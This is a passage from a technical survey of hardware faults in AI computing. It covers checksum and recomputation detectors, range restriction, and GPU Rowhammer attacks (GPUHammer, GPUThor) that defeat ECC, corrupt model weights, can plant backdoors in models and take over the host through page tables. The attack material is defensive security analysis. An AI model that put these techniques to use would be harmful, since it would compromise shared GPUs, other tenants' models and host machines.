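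Ma and colleagues suggest three explanations, one of which is that the errors were too small to exceed the threshold. This could hold even on machine 10, where wrong values in the forward pass of attention differed from the correct ones by an average of up to 1,120 times the correct value, because that figure measures relative size. If a value of 0.01 becomes 11, it has changed by more than 1,000 times its size, and a checksum could still miss it.

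The threshold they used was also very loose. It multiplies Ku by the largest row total of absolute values in each of the two matrices. For the random 4,096-wide matrices used earlier, each total is about 3,300, so the threshold is over 5,000. A single entry of the product, typically 64, would have to be wrong by more than 80 times that amount to trigger an alarm. *V-ABFT*'s practical threshold for the same matrices is about 1,000, even in bfloat16. The test therefore gained little from the extra precision of float32.

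Their second explanation is that the checks slowed the hardware, and a less busy chip makes fewer errors. Some evidence supports this. Machine 14 rarely made errors when Ma and colleagues compared results after every attention and feed-forward computation, but its gradients were wrong at every training step when they compared only once per step. Zheng and colleagues also found that error rates on two of ByteDance's GPUs fell when they added detailed monitoring.

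The third explanation is that the errors occurred outside the matrix multiplications. ByteDance's list of operations makes this plausible, at least for some of the machines. The test can't distinguish between the three explanations, which call for different remedies. A tighter threshold would help detect small errors, but no threshold will reveal a fault in an operation that has no checksum.

### Recomputation on spare machines

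Ma and colleagues conclude that recomputation may be the best way to detect silent corruption reliably. They propose adding a spare copy of the model to a data-parallel job, in which many groups of GPUs train identical copies on different data. At each step, the spare copy would process the same data as one of the groups. The system would compare their gradients during the gradient exchange that the job already performs.

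If the computation is deterministic, the gradients should match exactly, so the comparison needs no threshold. The comparison also covers normalisation, softmax and control logic, whichever unit is at fault. However, it checks only one group at a time. In a job with 128 groups, the spare copy would add less than 1% to the hardware, but it would check each group only about once every 128 steps. A defect that corrupted one step in 100 would continue for about 12,800 steps on average before a check coincided with an error.

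Google used a related approach for the first Gemini models. It repeated computations deterministically to isolate errors, and ran scanners on idle and spare machines. On earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could still take many hours. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system now repeats a training step as soon as its metrics look suspicious, and compares checksums of each device's intermediate results to find the source of the error. Because the checksums come from two runs of the same calculation, the method doesn't depend on the algebra of matrix multiplication. However, the check still starts only when a metric looks suspicious, and a machine like number 10 might never cause that.

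Other companies use repeated runs mainly to find the faulty machine once they suspect a fault. Adept, an AI company, concluded that a calculation was going wrong somewhere ECC did not protect. It ran the same deterministic training job on every machine and looked for one that gave a different result. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues built a similar tool that compares saved models from repeated runs on single servers. To make the results repeatable, they had to turn off some optimisations in FlashAttention.

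Many of the faults ByteDance's engineers found appeared only with certain operations and input values, so they wanted to repeat the exact work that had gone wrong. Their system, SDCHunter, first divides the job into two copies that process the same data, and compares results only where one section of the model passes them to the next. This narrows the search to a small group of GPUs and adds 3% to the running time, whereas comparing the results of every operation across the whole job would have made it nearly eight times slower. A detailed comparison then identifies the defective GPU while the main job continues on healthy hardware. SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents, but it can't always reproduce a fault quickly. On the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of repeated runs that gave a wrong result ranged from 100% to one in 100 million.

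### Checksums backed by recomputation

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a second ByteDance system, which returns to checksums in a more sensitive form. AEGIS computes the sums inside the multiplication routine, before the final rounding to bfloat16. If a mismatch exceeds a threshold that adapts during training, AEGIS saves the suspicious part of the calculation and repeats it when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It reports a fault only if the two results are not identical bit for bit. False alarms from the checksums therefore use a little computing time but don't stop the job, which makes a low threshold practical.

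AEGIS can also check FlashAttention. Attention gives each token a set of weights that add up to 1. The backward pass uses these weights to distribute the incoming gradients among the tokens, so the total going out must equal the total coming in. Suppose two tokens have incoming gradients of 10 and 20. The first token's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so its 10 is split into 7 and 3. The second token's weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so its 20 is split into 8 and 12. The outgoing gradients are 7 + 8 = 15 and 3 + 12 = 15, which add up to 30, the same as the incoming total. If an error in the softmax makes a token's weights add up to something other than 1, the two totals will generally differ.

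Like SpareTrain, AEGIS checks other operations, such as normalisation, by using the intermediate values that many training systems already compute twice. It keeps a compact fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second.

During 35 million GPU-hours of real training, AEGIS found 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs, and slowed training by 0.86%. Most of the incidents had not triggered alarms for infinite or undefined values. Other methods, such as periodic repeat runs, later found only one incident that AEGIS had missed. AEGIS's result is much better than the one in Ma and colleagues' appendix. However, the 18 incidents were found by all the checks combined, so they don't give a detection rate for checksums alone. AEGIS also checks only a sample of some operations to save time.

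Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one of the faulty GPUs with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. They then repeated the faulty multiplication 920,000 times. The correct answer was about −8.6 × 10^20, and the wrong answers were either close to zero, large with the wrong sign, or infinite. Range restriction would catch the infinite answers but accept those close to zero.

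AEGIS found one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Llama 3 had six interruptions, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, and Meta's 32,000-GPU run had about one per 1.5 million, assuming eight GPUs per server. These rates are surprisingly close, given that only ByteDance was checking the arithmetic continuously, but the agreement may be partly luck because the hardware and the definitions of an incident differed. At these rates, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a known case of silent corruption every 15 to 35 hours.

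## Attacks that flip bits in GPU memory

The faults described so far were accidents or researchers' imitations of them, but attackers can also cause memory faults deliberately. Rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip bits in them. A program can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data it has no permission to write.

Security researchers have studied Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory since 2014. The first attacks on the memory of discrete graphics cards came in 2025. Rowhammer attacks test ECC more severely than background radiation does, because an attacker can keep flipping bits until the error-correcting code fails.

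### One flipped bit in an image classifier

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The card has 48 GB of GDDR6, a type of memory that sits in separate chips around the processor. ECC is optional on this card, and they left it off. They produced eight bit flips across four banks (independent blocks of memory cells), with at least one in each bank.

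They then used four of these flips against five image classifiers with float16 weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attacker had only an ordinary user's privileges. Two of the flips could hit the top exponent bit of a weight. One of these reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The other two flips hit mantissa bits and lowered no network's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

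Float16 has five exponent bits, and flipping the top one from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent. This multiplies a small weight by 2^16, so 0.01 becomes about 655. That is far less than the 10^38 possible in bfloat16, but it was enough to ruin all five networks.

The accuracy figures are the worst of 50 attempts per network, each hitting a different weight. This selection has limited effect, because after eight attempts the networks had already lost over 99% of their accuracy on average. None of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, which limited the damage to models in that format. Lin and colleagues thought a longer search would probably find such a flip.

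All eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC can correct, as Lin and colleagues note. NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on and, in its July 2025 notice, credited the researchers with showing that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). That was true of the flips they had found, but the researchers had assumed ECC was off and left attacks on cards with ECC on to later work. They also warned that attacks with more flips might overwhelm ECC, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

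### Enough flips to defeat the code

A year later, members of the same group confirmed that warning. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, all with GDDR6. With ECC off, they attacked four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank:

| Card | Flips with the 2025 method | Flips with GPUThor | 16-byte words with two flips | 16-byte words with three flips |
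|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

On the same card, the improvement over the 2025 results ranges from 143 times on the A5000 to 2,602 times on the A6000. Lin and colleagues report an improvement of up to 23,500 times, but that figure compares the new results on an A5000 with the 2025 results on an A6000.

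Double flips are about as common as expected by chance. If *n* flips fall independently among *N* words, roughly *n*²/(2*N*) words will contain two. Four banks of the A6000 hold about 34 million 16-byte words, so 57,247 flips should produce about 49 doubles, and the test produced 53. For the A5000, the formula gives about 266, compared with 306 in the test. With 22 flips on the A6000, the expected number of doubles is about 7 in a million. An attacker who can produce enough single flips therefore doesn't need a way to aim two at the same word.

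The researchers tested only the A6000 with ECC on, because the cloud provider hosting the other three cards did not let them enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes a takeover of the host computer with ECC on for all four cards, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. Bit flips on the other three cards suggest that they would be vulnerable too, especially the A5000.

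On the protected A6000, the attack caused 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption across four banks. In the silent case, three bits flipped in one word and the decoder treated them as a single flip, which can happen with SEC-DED codes. The uncorrectable errors occurred about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. If each reset takes 0.3 hours, as in one study of cloud machines, the card would be unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day.

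An operator reading only the failure records might mistake an attack like this for a bad memory chip. The card replaces a row with a spare after an uncorrectable error, but each bank has only eight spares. After the ninth such error in one bank, within 18 hours, the A6000 marked itself as eligible for replacement.

NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, so Lin and colleagues inferred the layout from which errors the card corrected. They concluded that each 16 bytes of data has its own SEC-DED code with one byte of check bits. That can't be exactly right, because correcting any single flip in 128 data bits takes eight check bits, and detecting every double flip as well takes a ninth. Either the two halves of each 32-byte block share their check bits in some way, or the code misses some double flips, which would make the card less safe than its SEC-DED label implies.

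### From a flipped bit to control of the computer

The most serious result involves page tables rather than neural networks. GPU memory also holds these tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. A wrong entry can give a program access to memory that belongs to someone else.

In 2026, several groups used bit flips in the memory of GPUs without ECC to attack the rest of the computer. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes one of these attacks, GPUBreach, as leading to full system takeover. Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, covers two others that gave an attacker control of the main processor's memory. Both worked only when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach, was off.

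GPUThor achieved the same on the A6000 with ECC on. A program with no special privileges gained root access (full administrator control) to the host computer. The silent error allowed this even with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were also suitable for the attack, but Lin and colleagues demonstrated that route only with the IOMMU off.

Attackers could exploit detected errors because the A6000 did not stop programs immediately. Programs on the GPU kept running for up to about 10 milliseconds after the card detected an error, and they could read the corrupted data during that time. This was long enough to take over the machine through a corrupted page table, although such a delay hardly matters when the corrupted data is a chatbot's weights. Detecting errors is therefore not enough for security, since the hardware must also prevent programs from using the corrupted data.

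ECC still made the attack much slower. Without it, finding a suitable flip and taking control of the host took 1.1 minutes on the A6000. With it, finding suitable combinations of flips took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The delay gives an operator a chance to notice the attack.

### Cards and memory types without flips

The same GPUThor tests found no flips on several other NVIDIA products:

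| Memory type | Products with no flips |
|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 laptop chip, A10, L4, L40, workstation cards of the newer Ada generation |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | A30 |

GDDR6 alone therefore doesn't make a card vulnerable to this attack. The A10 and the RTX 3080 laptop chip also belong to the same Ampere generation as the four vulnerable cards. Memory chips have their own defences against Rowhammer, which Lin and colleagues suggest may differ between products. They also note that a different attack might succeed where theirs failed.

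Their list includes no GDDR7 cards and no HBM3 cards such as the H100. Tom's Hardware reports that another team found most of its 25 GDDR6 cards vulnerable but could not compromise the GDDR6X and GDDR7 cards it tested. The 2025 study found no bit flips on an A100, which uses HBM2e, but its method was much weaker than GPUThor's.

Such negative results are harder to interpret because HBM3 and GDDR7 chips have on-die ECC, which may hide bit flips from a tester. Earlier Rowhammer attacks have succeeded against DDR5 memory with on-die ECC. These tests provide no evidence that an attacker can flip bits in an H100, but they don't rule it out.

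### What changes when faults are chosen

The algebra of an error-correcting code is the same during an attack, but the practical value of SEC-DED depends on three or more flips in one word being very rare. Hardware engineers can justify that assumption for isolated, accidental flips by measuring how often they occur, but those measurements are almost no help in predicting how many flips an attacker can produce.

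In the fleet records described earlier, Huawei's HBM2 devices averaged 35 errors a month. Under attack, the A5000 produced up to 3,584 bit flips an hour, about 75,000 times the rate. The memory types differ and the two counts measure different things, but adjusting for these differences could not plausibly close the gap.

Scrubbing is also less useful against Rowhammer because the flips tend to recur in the same cells. An attacker who has found two weak cells in one word may be able to flip both again after a scrubbing pass.

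An attacker can also choose which data to damage. A random flip in a float16 weight has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. In the GPUHammer tests, the two exponent flips hit that bit in every model because the researchers knew where the weak cells were and could influence which data occupied them. A protection that stops 99% of harmful random faults may therefore stop almost none of an attacker's faults, if the attacker can find faults it misses and cause them repeatedly.

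Stronger codes also guarantee protection only up to a fixed number of errors. Lin and colleagues recommend chipkill-style codes, which would handle many of the double and triple flips they found. With a stronger code, an attacker needs more flips in one word, and at a given flip rate each additional flip makes a suitable word much rarer. But the 2026 results show how quickly the number of available flips can grow.

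### What checksums and range restriction can add

None of these studies tested matrix checksums or range restriction against the attack, though the GPUHammer paper mentions checksums as a possible defence. The likely value of both methods therefore has to be inferred from how they work.

Stored weight checksums should catch the exponent flips that ruined the image classifiers, since a weight that jumps from 0.01 to 655 will usually cause a mismatch far above the threshold. They would often miss a mantissa flip, because the threshold has to allow for rounding error. An operator can avoid rounding by periodically adding up the weights' stored bit patterns as integers, and any single flip changes that total. Two flips can cancel, so a cryptographic hash would be better against an attacker, because it is designed to make it very hard to find changes that leave the hash the same.

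The reference sums or hashes need protection too. If they are stored in the same GPU memory as the weights, an attacker who can write anywhere in that memory can change both. Keeping them on a separate machine would help, but only if the comparison also runs somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

Range restriction would probably limit the harm from the same large weights, but it would do less against an attacker who wants something subtler than to destroy accuracy. The GPUHammer paper cites earlier work in which chosen bit flips gave a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only for certain inputs. A backdoored model can behave normally on all other inputs, and its activations need not be unusually large.

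RangeGuard would contain many double flips in weights. Page tables, which GPUThor attacked, would still need an exact code.

The network's checks don't cover the GPU's page tables. A corrupted page table can let another program read the host's memory even when the matrix products are correct and every activation is in range. Once that program has root access, it can replace the model file or turn off the checks.

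In its updated notice, NVIDIA recommends using ECC, enabling the IOMMU, reviewing which users share a GPU, and monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among research institutions, summarises the notice and warns against treating ECC as a complete defence. According to NVIDIA, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to the host. The IOMMU did limit this route in the GPUThor tests, where the only takeover demonstrated with it on depended on the single silent error.

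ECC can also alert operators to an attack, because an attack that flips thousands of bits will usually cause a sudden rise in corrected errors. However, the A6000's counter of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand. Silent errors also don't trigger row replacement, so an operator who watches only for replaced rows would miss them.

Giving each customer a separate GPU prevents one customer from corrupting another's weights, but it doesn't protect the host from untrusted code on that GPU. Memory can address the problem more directly by counting how often each row is activated and refreshing the neighbouring rows before they lose too much charge. Owners can't add this feature to existing cards, and OSG notes that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

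## Measured costs and how combined designs divide the work

NVIDIA recommends ECC as a defence against Rowhammer, but on the cards the attacks affected, ECC takes up memory and slows programs down. Checksums and range restriction also add overhead. The published figures are hard to compare because they have different baselines, and some exclude part of the work.

### ECC on a workstation card

Lin and colleagues measured the effects of ECC on the RTX A6000, the card they attacked in 2025. ECC slowed AI programs from MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests, by 3 to 10%. It also reduced memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, by up to 12%. The check bits take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the card's 48 GB. They sit in a separate region of the same memory, so the card uses some of its bandwidth to fetch them. The slowdown is probably smaller on data-centre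 GPUs with HBM, where the 2 check bytes come with each 32-byte block.

ECC is off by default on the A6000. An administrator can turn it on with one command and a reboot, but a customer who rents the card may not have permission. *GPUBreach* (2026), which describes one of the attacks that take over the host computer, reports that two cloud providers rent out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default because it reduces speed and available memory.

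### Checksums inside the matrix routines

Altenbernd and colleagues built checksums and their simpler norm bound into matrix routines and timed three Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on NVIDIA L40S GPUs. Each run used a 256-token prompt and processed 1 to 64 requests at once. Averaged over these batch sizes, checksums added about 6 to 13% to the running time, depending on the model and the length of the answer. The norm bound added less than 5%, and almost nothing for the two larger models.

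The 6 to 13% overhead excludes calculating the thresholds and protecting attention. Altenbernd and colleagues timed the threshold calculation separately, in unoptimised Python. It took about a third as long with the norm bound as with *V-ABFT*'s checksums, and preparing the weight statistics in advance cut the checksums' threshold time by 40 to 75%. *FT-Transformer*, which builds checks into the attention routine, reports an average overhead of 13.9%. This can't be added directly to the 6 to 13% because the two percentages are shares of different running times.

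The measured slowdown also depends on the baseline. Altenbernd and colleagues compared their protected routines with unprotected ones also written in Triton, so an operator who currently uses a faster library from the chip maker could lose more than 13% by switching. The 11.98% slowdown on Huawei's chips is a useful cross-check because it comes from production routines that also set the thresholds.

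### Why the cost varies by layer

A GPU can run short of either arithmetic or memory bandwidth, and the cost of a check depends on which one it competes for. In 2021, Kosaian and Rashmi used this to choose a checking method for each layer of a network. A layer's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Arithmetic, and not memory, limits the layer's speed if

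operations / bytes moved > operations per second / bytes per second

where the right-hand side describes the chip at full speed. The NVIDIA T4 can perform 65 trillion 16-bit operations and move 320 billion bytes per second, so its dividing line is 203 operations per byte. The layers of ResNet-50 ranged from 1 to 511 when the network processed a high-definition image.

Above the line, the tensor cores are busy, so a check should add as little arithmetic as possible. Kosaian and Rashmi use the single-sum check for these layers, with weight sums computed in advance. Below the line, the tensor cores spend much of their time waiting for data, so extra arithmetic adds almost no time if it needs no more data. Each GPU thread therefore checks the small block of the product it is computing, using numbers it has already loaded, even though many threads end up computing the same sums. Before deployment,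 the software times both methods on every layer and keeps the faster one, which is usually the one the rule would pick.

On a T4, choosing the check for each layer cut the overhead from 17% to 4.6% for Coral, a small network that filters video, and from 5.3% to 3.5% for Wide-ResNet-50, a large image classifier. Across 14 networks, the overhead was 1.09 to 5.3 times lower than when using the single-sum check in every layer. In tests on square matrices, the per-thread check had up to 6.5 times less overhead than the single-sum check below the line, while the single-sum check had up to 14 times less above it. Kosaian and Rashmi also tried having each thread repeat its multiplications, which added more than 70% to the time for the largest matrices.

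The measurements covered running time but not how many errors the checks caught, and the two methods probably differ there too. The per-thread check adds up fewer numbers, so it should accumulate less rounding error and be able to detect smaller errors. But it doesn't use stored weight sums, so it can't detect weights that changed in memory, and it relies more heavily on ECC.

Kosaian and Rashmi's rule is easy to apply to language models, though they didn't test any. Suppose a layer has 4,096-by-4,096 weights of 2 bytes each. To generate one token for one user, the GPU reads every weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. The intensity is about 1 operation per byte, far below the T4's 203. Serving 64 users at once raises it to about 62, and reaching 203 takes about 225 users. The GPU processes all of a prompt's tokens together, so a 2,000-token prompt gives an intensity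 of about 1,000. The same layer would therefore suit the single-sum check while the model processes a long prompt, and the per-thread check while it generates the answer.

Measurements by Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that a check can add overhead even when arithmetic units are idle. Their checksums had the most overhead relative to the norm bound at small batch sizes, where the arithmetic units have the least to do, and the gap nearly closed at a batch size of 64. They used one checksum method throughout, and its overhead at small batch sizes may have come from moving data or from steps that take the same time however small the product is.

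### Range restriction and other changes to the network

Clipping a value takes only a comparison with each limit, so the measured overheads are low. For FT2, Sun and colleagues report an average overhead of 3.42% on A100 and H100 GPUs, and the limits take up at most 512 bytes. They kept the overhead down by restricting only the critical layers and by merging clipping and NaN replacement into one operation. Restricting every layer would nearly double the overhead. The 2.4% that Chen and colleagues report for Ranger comes from much smaller image networks and excludes the time spent recording limits before deployment. For language models, this recording took up to 36.7 hours even on an H100.

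Low overhead is of little use if a method misses most of the faults. When Sun and colleagues flipped exponent bits in a Llama 2 model that was solving mathematics problems, Ranger lowered the SDC rate by only 0.28 percentage points. Ranger restricts the activation functions but none of the model's linear layers, where the faults occurred. FT2 lowered the rate to 0.19%.

Other kinds of application-level hardening can slow a model as much as checksums do. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes a defence against deliberate bit flips that transforms a model's weights before deployment and its activations to match while the model runs. On an NVIDIA H200, this added 5.2 to 14.1% to the time needed to read the prompt and 0.5 to 9.8% to the time needed to generate text. Even Park and colleagues' system, which runs every training operation twice, has an overhead of no more than 14%. These ranges overlap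 so much that speed alone is a poor reason to choose one level of protection over another.

The levels differ much more in what they do and who can use them:

| | ECC | Matrix checksums | Range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults covered | Flipped bits in protected memory, up to the code's limit | Errors in matrix multiplication that exceed the threshold | Values outside the normal range, whatever caused them |
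| Action on finding a fault | Restores the exact bits, or stops the program if it can't | Repeats the multiplication or repairs the entry | Continues with a substitute value |
| Added running time | 3–10% on an A6000 | About 6–13% in language models, without attention or thresholds | 3.42% for FT2, 2.4% for Ranger |
| Who can install it | The chip maker; an administrator can switch it on where it is optional | Whoever maintains the matrix library | The model's owner |
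| Works on chips already bought | Only if the chip has it | Yes | Yes |

### An illustration with invented numbers

The protection from combining levels depends on the mix of faults and how much the levels overlap. As an example with invented rates, suppose that 1,000 faults occur, 700 in memory and 300 in arithmetic. ECC stops 99% of the memory faults, checksums catch 180 of the arithmetic faults, and range restriction removes 60% of the faults that remain.

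| Protections in use | Faults left |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Checksums | 820 |
| Range restriction | 400 |
| Checksums and range restriction | 328 |
| ECC | 307 |
| ECC and checksums | 127 |
| ECC and range restriction | 123 |
| All three | 51 |

With these rates, an operator who turned off ECC and kept the other two would have 328 faults left instead of 51.

The figure of 51 is too optimistic because it assumes that range restriction works as well on faults that escape the other checks as on faults in general. Of the 127 faults left by ECC and checksums, 120 are arithmetic errors that the checksums missed, and many of them would be small. If range restriction alone would catch 180 of the 300 arithmetic faults, but checksums already catch 168 of those, then adding range restriction removes only 12 of the remaining 120, or 10%. If it also removes 10% of the 7 memory faults, about 114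 faults remain.

Checksums and range restriction probably overlap in this way because both mainly detect large numerical errors. ECC overlaps with them less because it restores a weight whether the bit flip changed its value by a lot or a little.

Some faults can get past ECC, checksums and range restriction together. If a control fault makes the chip load the wrong block of weights, the block's ECC bits are valid, the checksums still match, and the resulting activations may well be of normal size. Adding range restriction to the other two methods does not catch such a fault, however high its coverage when tested separately.

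To find the real overlap, researchers have to test the protections together, as the neutron-beam test of DieHardNet did for ECC and hardening. They should count wrong answers as well as faults. Some of the 114 faults left in the example could be harmless, since many small errors never change the output.

### SAVE: sorting bits by the protection they need

Some designs deliberately split the work. RangeGuard (Ko and colleagues) can keep exact codes for addresses while it bounds the errors in weights. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits the work by bit within each number. It is designed for GPUs in cars, drones and satellites, many of which have no ECC or have more bit flips than ECC can correct. The paper cites an estimate of 16 million bit flips a day on one satellite, or about 185 per second.

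NVIDIA's Orin, a chip for cars and robots, has a small region of memory that Zheng and colleagues treat as free of bit flips. It holds only about 6 MB, and running a whole network from it would take more than 1,000 times as long. SAVE therefore sorts the bits of each intermediate value into three groups:

- *Robust bits* barely affect the result. They include low mantissa bits whose flips change a value by less than 10^-5.
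- *Ranging bits* must have a known value. If a layer's output always lies between 0.15 and 0.26, the first eight bits of each 32-bit number are always 00111110. A flip in any of them puts the number outside the range, so a simple comparison reveals it.
- *Vulnerable bits* are all the others. Only repeating the calculation can reveal a flip in one of them.

The software works out these groups before deployment. It starts from the known range of the inputs, such as pixel values, and uses the fixed weights to calculate the range of each layer's output in turn. This took less than 10 seconds for every model tested.

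While the network runs, the blocks of activations with the most vulnerable bits go into the reliable memory. The weights stay in ordinary GPU memory because the CPU has a clean copy. After each layer, the GPU sends that layer's weights to the CPU, which compares them with its copy while the GPU computes the next layer. For activations in ordinary memory, SAVE checks the ranging bits and has the CPU repeat the multiplications in low-precision integer arithmetic, which is faster than repeating them in full. If a check fails, the GPU restarts from the faulty layer. SAVE uses ranges only to find errors and then recomputes the value, whereas Ranger substitutes another value and continues.

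Zheng and colleagues tested SAVE with simulated bit flips. Image classifiers and a decision-making model stayed within about 1% of their normal accuracy with up to 4,096 flips. Without protection, three consecutive flips pushed accuracy below 5%. SAVE increased running time by 8% on average, but by 10 to 15% in the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of one image classifier, because shorter numbers have fewer robust bits. It also used 20% more of the main processor's time.

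Zheng and colleagues count a halted program as a wrong result, so ECC drops to 0% accuracy in their comparison as soon as two bits flip. SAVE depends on hardware protection elsewhere, because they assume that the GPU's caches and registers, its program code and the main processor's memory have no bit flips. SAVE therefore replaces ECC only in the GPU's main memory.

They leave language models to future work, partly because the KV cache would need protection. They also argue that chatbot users can easily spot an irrelevant reply, but many wrong replies are relevant. Sun and colleagues' example of a silent error is the answer "There are 4 people" when the correct number is 5.

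### Training a network to tolerate shortened sums

Lowering a chip's voltage could save a lot of energy, because the energy needed to switch a logic gate rises with the square of the voltage. Cutting the voltage by 30% roughly halves the energy. But a low-voltage chip makes errors constantly, so repeating a layer after every error is impractical. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, consider a chip that detects arithmetic errors but relies on the network to tolerate them.

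The chip detects errors using remainders. Each number carries its remainder after division by a small number, such as 7. To check 12 × 5, the chip multiplies the remainders, 5 and 5, to get 25, which leaves 4 when divided by 7. The correct product, 60, also leaves 4. If a fault turns 60 into 61, the remainder is 5 and the check fails. The check would miss an error that is a multiple of 7.

A matrix multiplication consists of long sums of products. After every four products, the chip checks the running total. If the check fails, the chip discards those four products and continues from the previous total. The final sum is then missing only four products out of perhaps several thousand, however large the original error was.

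Detection needs much less hardware than correction. In an example with 12-bit numbers, carrying a 3-bit remainder enlarges the arithmetic circuits by a few percent. Correcting the errors in hardware could easily take more circuitry than the multiplications do.

A language model trained without faults performs poorly when products are missing. McCourt and colleagues found that at high fault rates, such models could even get worse with more training data. They therefore trained thousands of models, with 8 million to 930 million parameters, while randomly dropping groups of four products, each with a probability of up to 20%. These models lost almost no capability until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in their training.

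McCourt and colleagues measured how much of a model's capacity this tolerance takes up by asking how large an ordinary model on reliable hardware would have to be to predict text equally well. If a hardened model with 900 million parameters only matches an ordinary one with 600 million, two-thirds of its capacity is useful. This share fell as the models grew, then rose again beyond a certain size. They infer that the models learn something closer to an efficient error-correcting code, because the share should have kept falling if the models were keeping several copies of everything. They have not yet looked for such a code in the weights.

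Hardened models also need more training data to reach the same quality, and the extra amount grows with the fault rate. The energy saved in use has to make up for the energy spent on this longer training.

These experiments simulated all faults and assumed that the chip detected every error. A real remainder check would miss some, and the model would then receive a kind of wrong number that was absent from its training. The simulation also kept the stored weights and the normalisation and nonlinear steps free of faults. Reliable circuits could handle those steps with little overhead, since matrix products make up more than 99% of the operations in large models, but the weights would still need reliable memory.

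The largest models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters. McCourt and colleagues estimate that extending the experiments to models about 100 times larger would take around 100 million GPU-hours, about as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.
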